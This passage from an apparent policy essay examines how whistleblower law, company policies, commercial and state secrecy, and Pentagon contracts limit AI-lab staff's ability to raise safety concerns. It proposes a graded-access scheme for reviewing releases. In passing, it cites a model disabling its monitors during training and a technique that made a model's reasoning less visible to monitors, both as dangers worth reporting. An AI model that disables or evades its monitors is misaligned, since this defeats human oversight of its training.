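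New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents from January 2027. It has no whistleblower provision, so workers would rely on Section 740 of the state's general labour law. Section 740 protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no illegal act is involved. It also covers contractors and sets no minimum number of victims, so for many workers it is better than California's specialised law.

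In the European Union, whistleblower protection depends on a breach of the law, and since August 2026 the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise during development. A training run that seems lawful might therefore breach the Act if managers knew that the model was disabling its monitors and did nothing. The Directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking its letter, and the researcher needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her report is covered.

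She could report to the European AI Office, which runs a confidential channel for such reports. She could go public if the company ignored the danger and the authorities failed to act in time, or immediately if the danger to the public were imminent. But the AI Act's duties concern models for the European market, so a model that the company kept for internal use in California might fall outside them. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip, but European law would be unlikely to protect her from being fired.

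British law protects a worker who speaks out if she reasonably believes that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered" and that disclosure is in the public interest. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a suspected breach of legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as meaning more probable than not. A company could argue that a researcher who fears a 10 percent chance of disaster is not protected, because she does not think disaster likely. She could reply that a 10 percent chance of being killed already endangers people, which seems the more natural reading. No tribunal appears to have decided this question in a case about AI.

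She would also need someone to tell. British law makes it easiest to report to the employer or to a regulator on an official list, if the matter falls within that regulator's responsibilities. But no British regulator is responsible for approving training runs. She could go to an outside expert or a journalist only under stricter conditions, such as having already told her employer, and a tribunal would have to find her choice reasonable.

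The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and a matching bill followed in the House. It would protect employees who report that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. It would also stop companies from making employees sign away these rights or take their claims to private arbitration. The bill seems not to have moved past committee, and the House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October had to ask him for a promise.

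Employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, can also use securities law. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars these companies from punishing employees who report fraud against shareholders. If a company had told investors that it monitored every training run closely, an employee who knew that it did not could report the false statement. But the law protects shareholders' money, so if the company had told investors about the danger honestly, she would have no fraud to report.

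None of the American laws in the table would protect her for taking the evidence to METR, which is neither her manager nor a public body. Korbak and Balesni had the same problem. If either sued OpenAI under SB 53, his stronger claim would rest on the warnings he gave his managers. He would have to show that they met the Act's test of danger and contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for independent reasons. A lawsuit could therefore bring out the evidence that neither side has published.

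### What company policies promise

An employee who discovers a problem will usually check her company's policy before the law. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, graded nine developers in July. In governance and accountability, a category that covers more than whistleblowing, the best received a B and four received an F.

A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) had compared the policies themselves. It scored seven developers and, as a benchmark, ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems. These are some of the scores out of ten.

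| | Overall | Reporting channels and access | Range of people protected | Ease of finding the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 6.3 | 3 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 2.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 5.1 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek and Zhipu AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ISO 37002 | 8.35 | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |

All the developers did badly on the range of people they protect. The institute's standard is that a policy should cover contractors, suppliers and former employees as well as current staff. Overall scores were low partly because assessors cannot give credit for undisclosed protections. In the institute's survey of November 2025, OpenAI pointed to its public policy, while Anthropic and xAI said they had unpublished policies (Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025)). The Information has since reported that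 Anthropic took steps to improve how it handles complaints and that OpenAI then updated its own policy, so the scores may understate what both now offer.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), OpenAI's whistleblowing policy provides a hotline and promises confidentiality, an investigation and no retaliation. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written before the policy was updated, noted that reports went through the legal department, which would also defend the company if the employee sued. OpenAI can also end most employees' contracts at any time, and an employee who loses her job may lose millions of dollars in future shares. A hotline run by an outside firm that reported to the board's safety committee would avoid the legal department's conflict of interest, but it would not remove the financial risk to employees.

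Employees also have to trust the channel enough to use it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former staff and contractors at frontier developers and found that many did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. One said that asking about the procedure felt uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using it. According to a former insider, managers automatically learned which employees had taken the whistleblowing training (AIWI's *AI Companies*). These accounts are anonymous and the group does not say how common such fears are, but the retaliation they describe would be very hard to prove in court.

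The initiative wants developers to publish their policies and also their results, including the number of reports, how each type of case ended, and how many of the people who reported later left. A small number of reports could mean that little had gone wrong or that few people dared to report it. The initiative cites research on more than 1,000 listed American companies, which found that those with more internal reports later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits. When the initiative rated OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, none of the six published such figures. One company, which the initiative has not named, responded to its campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

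## How commercial and security secrecy limit participation

AI developers have opposed whistleblower laws by arguing that staff might expose trade secrets. They can use the same argument to withhold information from a union, an employee director or a safety committee. The strength of the argument depends on the kind of secret.

### What developers keep secret, and why

| Secret | Main reason | Who can lawfully know | Harm from disclosure |
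|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Rivals | Staff with access, and outsiders who agree to confidentiality | A competitor copies years of work |
| Model weights | Theft | The few employees whose work requires access | A thief runs the model without its safeguards |
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse | Testers, government evaluators, companies repairing the weaknesses | Attackers learn what to ask for |
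| Unpublished financial results | Securities law | Staff and advisers who must not trade on them | Insiders profit at other investors' expense |
| Classified work | State secrecy | People with a clearance and a need to know | An enemy learns of military plans or methods |

Staff can judge a release without some of the information a company keeps secret, such as the model's weights. People don't find out whether a model is dangerous by reading its weights, so a company can guard them as closely as it likes without becoming less accountable.

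Information about training methods is harder to separate from information about safety. Rivals would have liked to copy the technique that made Astra's reasoning less visible, but anyone monitoring the model needed to know about it. A staff committee could still have discussed the loss of visibility without learning how the technique worked.

The evidence that staff need about dangerous capabilities is often the same text that an attacker wants, and each additional person with access gives attackers another way to reach it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a handful of large technology firms so that they could test their own products against it. On the day of this limited release, unauthorised users reportedly reached the model through a contractor's access, according to attacksurfaceai's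 *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

When employees own shares, managers have a legitimate reason to tell very few people about financially sensitive decisions. Suppose Anthropic told all 5,300 employees on Thursday that it might postpone a release planned for Monday by a month. If the news was likely to move the share price, none of them could lawfully sell their shares until the company announced it. Managers could still tell five elected delegates who had agreed not to trade.

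### What representatives may learn and repeat

The law can require a representative to keep information secret, which lets her use it in negotiations but prevents her from explaining her position to the people who elected her. It can also let the employer withhold the information from her, in which case she can do neither.

German works council members must keep information confidential if the employer has expressly declared it a business secret, it is actually secret, and the company has a legitimate interest in protecting it. The duty continues after they leave office, and breaking it can bring up to a year in prison. Council members may discuss these secrets with one another and with the employee directors on the supervisory board. If managers withhold business secrets from the economic committee, a conciliation panel can decide whether managers must disclose them.

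European Union law sets similar minimum rules. Under a 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees, an employer may withhold information if disclosing it would, by objective criteria, seriously harm the business, but member states must let representatives challenge the refusal. A 2025 revision of the rules on European works councils will also require managers to give reasons when they impose confidentiality. The trade secrets directive allows workers to disclose a secret to their representatives when the representatives need it to do their job. A tester in Paris could rely on this rule to take her results to the company's social and economic committee.

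Passing the information on is riskier. In 2000 Knud Grøngaard, an employee director at the Danish financial group RealDanmark, told the president of his union, Allan Bang, about a planned merger. Bang told colleagues, and one of them bought shares. Danish prosecutors charged both men with disclosing inside information. The European Court of Justice held in 2005 that such a disclosure is lawful only if it is strictly necessary for the person's duties, and Denmark's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2009. An employee director at a listed AI developer would have to apply the same test before telling her union that a release was in doubt.

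British law gives a recognised union the right to information it needs for collective bargaining. But employers can withhold information they received in confidence, or whose disclosure would harm national security or cause substantial injury to the business. A union can complain to the Central Arbitration Committee, but if a minister certifies that disclosure would harm national security, the committee must accept the certificate as conclusive. A minister might sign such a certificate for a Google contract with the British armed forces, but Google could not sign one itself.

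In the US Supreme Court case *Detroit Edison* (1979), a union wanted the confidential aptitude tests that the company had used to reject union members for promotion. The company feared that copies would circulate and ruin the tests, so it offered to show them to a psychologist chosen by the union. The Court held that the labour board had been wrong to order the company to give the tests to the union directly. An AI developer could similarly offer to show dangerous test results to a computer security expert chosen by the union.

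In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to employees and contractors who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher worried about a dangerous but lawful training run would need some other protection. The Act also does not cover showing the secret to a union or an outside evaluator.

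### Knowing one part of a project

Developers also keep secrets from their own staff. OpenAI uses "information tenting", which limits employees to projects they have specific clearance for. While it was developing o1, a model released in 2024, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company tightened its security further in 2025, after accusations that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to build its own.

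The security case for such compartmentalisation is strong. An employee who can open only the files for her own project can steal less, and so can a hacker who takes over her account. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

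Secrecy also makes a project hard to judge. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting walled off even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. The effect on participation could be worse. A tester may know that a model can break into networks, a salesperson that a customer wants it for attacks, and an engineer that the customer's version refuses fewer requests. Each might find nothing to object to, though all three would object if they could share what they knew.

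Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, shows how managers can use secrecy to avoid scrutiny by their own staff. Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees knew about it when Ryan Gallagher revealed it in August 2018. He later reported that executives had shut members of the security and privacy teams out of meetings about the project. Once staff knew, about 1,400 of them signed a letter of protest, and Google eventually dropped the project. Google could have protected the code from theft without hiding the project's purpose from the people whose job was to review it.

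Developers can put tighter limits on what people copy than on what they know. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that employees ask a co-worker to approve temporary access for a stated reason. This makes theft harder without stopping anyone from discussing what a project is for.

Telling workers what their work is for may improve it. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young army technicians at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, finished three problems in nine months without knowing what they were calculating. After he got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. His group had also changed its methods, so learning the purpose probably does not explain all of the improvement.

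### The Pentagon agreements

The Pentagon's agreements with AI developers combine commercial secrecy with state secrecy. In July 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. On 1 May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, would supply AI to classified networks for "lawful operational use". According to Breaking Defense (2026), these networks include those for secret data and for the most highly classified systems.

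The terms of Google's deal with the Pentagon are known mainly from a report by The Information. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* relays that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose" and that Google will help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. According to the contract, the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this wording has no legal force because it expresses a wish, not a prohibition. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

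OpenAI published some of the clauses in its contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI keeps full control of its "safety stack", the filters and checks around the model. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, so it expects to be able to verify that nobody crosses its limits, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers will be involved. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

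OpenAI therefore has more control than Google over what its model will do, but neither company can overrule a lawful military operation. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*, Altman told staff that they might think one strike was good and another invasion bad, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that." There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a government, whereas a supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle would answer only to its owners. But that argument concerns decisions in the field and doesn't justify keeping staff from reading the terms before their company signs.

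Employees without a security clearance can read what the companies publish, journalists find out and the government releases. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) described more than 400 pages that the publication obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They showed that OpenAI would place engineers in military settings that could include combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in the field. The Pentagon had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section, the part staff would most want to read, and had not yet released the equivalent papers on its other suppliers' classified work.

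Even the released pages did not establish whether OpenAI had agreed to supply a model with "minimal refusal rates". One version of its contract asked for this, but OpenAI said that version was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this hours later. OpenAI's account may well be right, but an employee could not check it without seeing the final contract.

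Congress knew little more. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in July that the Pentagon had told lawmakers nothing about the substance of the eight contracts except the standard of lawful use, and she asked for their full text.

A clearance might not have helped with the hardest questions, because the companies themselves may not know how the military uses their models. When a reporter asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept. The Google employees who opposed the Pentagon agreement had warned of uses "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", The Next Web reported. They also asked for details of Google's existing defence contracts and for a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz.

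### Unions at GCHQ and in nuclear weapons work

The British government once treated union membership as a threat to official secrets. GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, had allowed and encouraged its staff to join unions since 1947. On 25 January 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government announced, without consultation, that it would ban unions there from 1 March. It offered each employee £1,000 for the lost rights. Most accepted, and the government later dismissed 14 who refused.

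The government was concerned about strikes rather than leaks. Staff took industrial action seven times between 1979 and 1981, and about a quarter of them stopped work on one day in March 1981. The unions offered to guarantee that they would not disrupt essential operations, but Thatcher rejected the offer.

The unions went to court, and in November 1984 the House of Lords ruled against them. The judges agreed that staff could normally have expected to be consulted. They required evidence that national security was the government's real reason for not consulting them, and accepted its statement that consultation might have provoked the strikes it feared. They left ministers to decide whether security justified the ban. GCHQ allowed a staff association in place of the unions, but the official who certifies unions refused to recognise it as independent because it relied on the approval of GCHQ's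 director.

Tony Blair's new government lifted the ban in May 1997, and a civil service union has represented GCHQ staff since. The agency's work remained just as secret, so secrecy had not made the ban necessary. However, the unions there negotiate over pay and conditions and do not decide whose messages the agency intercepts.

American nuclear weapons workers have unions. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles US warheads, about 1,100 members of the Metal Trades Council went on strike in 2015 over pensions and health benefits. They had clearances, and could bargain and picket without revealing anything about the weapons. Federal rules for such plants also let workers refuse a task they reasonably believe puts them in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and let their representatives accompany safety inspectors. Secrecy evidently does not rule out a right to refuse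 dangerous work, at least when the worker is the one in danger.

The US government has also used security as a reason to restrict who may represent workers. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission told General Electric not to recognise the United Electrical Workers at its Knolls atomic laboratory, because the union's officers had not sworn that they were not communists.

Objecting to the purpose of secret work is harder still. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists on the atomic bomb project in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan before the country had been given a chance to surrender on publicly stated terms. They had to send it through official channels, and it never reached President Truman. The army then kept the petition classified for more than a decade.

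### Representatives with clearances

Staff could elect delegates to review classified contracts, but the delegates would need government security clearances. Under current US rules, an employer must sponsor each clearance and may do so only for the minimum number of people it needs to perform its contracts. It is unclear whether a delegate whose job is to question a contract would count as someone needed to perform it. Clearance holders must also normally be US citizens, which excludes most of the roughly 1,000 staff in DeepMind's London office.

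A delegate with a security clearance would also depend on the government's goodwill, because officials who disliked her questions could end her access and leave her little chance of reversing the decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance, and courts have since been very reluctant to do so. Even a delegate with a seat on the company's board might not see classified information, because a company with classified contracts can pass a resolution that excludes uncleared directors from it.

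British courts have long used a similar arrangement. When the government relies on secret evidence, it can appoint a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who sees the evidence and argues on behalf of the person excluded from the hearing. The advocate can expose weak evidence, but after seeing it generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission, even to ask whether there is an innocent explanation. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court approved this procedure for an immigration officer who had lost his clearance and claimed discrimination.

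A staff delegate with a security clearance would have the same difficulty. She could tell the board's cleared members that a contract was worse than managers had implied, but her colleagues almost nothing. They would have to decide whether to re-elect her without knowing what she had done.

### Independent experts and review

An expert who reports only conclusions can give staff an answer without revealing secrets. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a device for checking stored weapons plutonium. It would measure the plutonium behind an "information barrier" and display only whether the material had passed, so inspectors would learn nothing about the weapon's design. Such a test depends on both sides agreeing in advance what counts as a pass. An AI developer and its staff could agree on a threshold for a model's hacking ability,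 but would find it harder to agree on whether a military contract was acceptable.

In March 2026, Jasmine Wang, a safety employee whom OpenAI dismissed later that year, asked for "independent legal counsel" to analyse the amended terms of the company's Pentagon deal, according to Gold, in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*. This would have been fairly easy to arrange. The Pentagon later released hundreds of pages of its AI contracts to a news organisation, so a lawyer who had promised confidentiality could surely have read at least as much.

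Anthropic gives some readers more access than others to some of its safety evidence. The public version of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out text that could help people misuse the model or that is commercially sensitive. Technical employees and some outside reviewers can read the full text, and the company asks reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of such reports, and reviewers have needed its approval. This makes it harder for managers to choose a lenient reviewer. But managers still write the reports, which is why GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that the system largely relies on self-reporting.

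Reviewers who can only comment cannot make a company reveal anything. Under American rules on dangerous chemicals, a manufacturer can keep an ingredient's identity secret, but exposed workers and their representatives can request it in writing if they have a health reason and agree to keep it confidential. If the manufacturer refuses, they can take the dispute to the federal workplace safety agency, which can order disclosure. No comparable rule applies to AI developers. California's SB 53 lets them redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but the law gives staff no way to demand that text.

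Courts can also review secrecy claims, but they are slow. The Intercept published its contract papers about 14 months after the companies signed the original agreements.

### A graded-access scheme for the Monday release

A developer could combine these remedies by giving different people different amounts of information about a release.

| Who | What they see | What they can repeat |
|---|---|---|
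| All staff | The release date, the length of testing and the number of objections | Everything, inside the company |
| Five elected delegates | Test scores, and the objections without technical details | Their decision and general reasons |
| An independent expert | The full test records, including working attacks | Answers to the delegates' questions |
| One cleared delegate | The terms of any classified version, and its test results | Details to cleared directors only |

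On Wednesday, staff learn that nine of the fourteen testers object to the Monday release and that testing lasted a week. On Thursday, the delegates see that the model gave usable help with breaking into networks in 18 of 600 attempts. The company's rules allow help that only repeats public information, so the delegates ask the expert whether any of the 18 answers went further. On Saturday, she reports that 15 described well-known methods and three did not. The delegates send a written dissent to the board's safety committee, and the committee must answer it before the model can be released. The expert is the only person outside the testing team who has seen a working attack.

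The scheme fails if managers can decide alone which information belongs at which level. They might argue that attackers could learn from the figure of 18 in 600 how often to try, and show it only to the expert. The delegates would then not know what to ask her. They could appeal to an outside reviewer, but a ruling that takes ten days would come too late for a release planned for Monday. The release would have to wait for the ruling, and the reviewer would have to rule within perhaps three working days so that delegates could not use appeals merely to cause delay.

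Staff must also trust a conclusion that they cannot check. If the expert is wrong about the three answers, the product group loses its bonus for nothing, and the delegates cannot show their colleagues the evidence. A second expert would help, as would a rule that the company publishes the records internally once software makers have fixed the weaknesses. Security researchers often give a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

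The worst failure would come from a classified version of the model. Suppose the company also plans to give the Pentagon a version that refuses fewer requests. The fourteen testers have never used it, and the government declines to give the delegate a security clearance. The other delegates might then approve the public model without knowing that another version exists, and managers could tell worried staff that their representatives had reviewed the release. To prevent this, the delegates should state in their approval exactly which version they examined, and the company should have to tell them whether any other version exists, unless that fact is classified.

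No arrangement inside the company can make the government give a delegate a security clearance. The company has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it could insist on her clearance as a term. If the Pentagon refused, managers could still sign, but they would have to tell staff that nobody they had elected could see how the military used their work.
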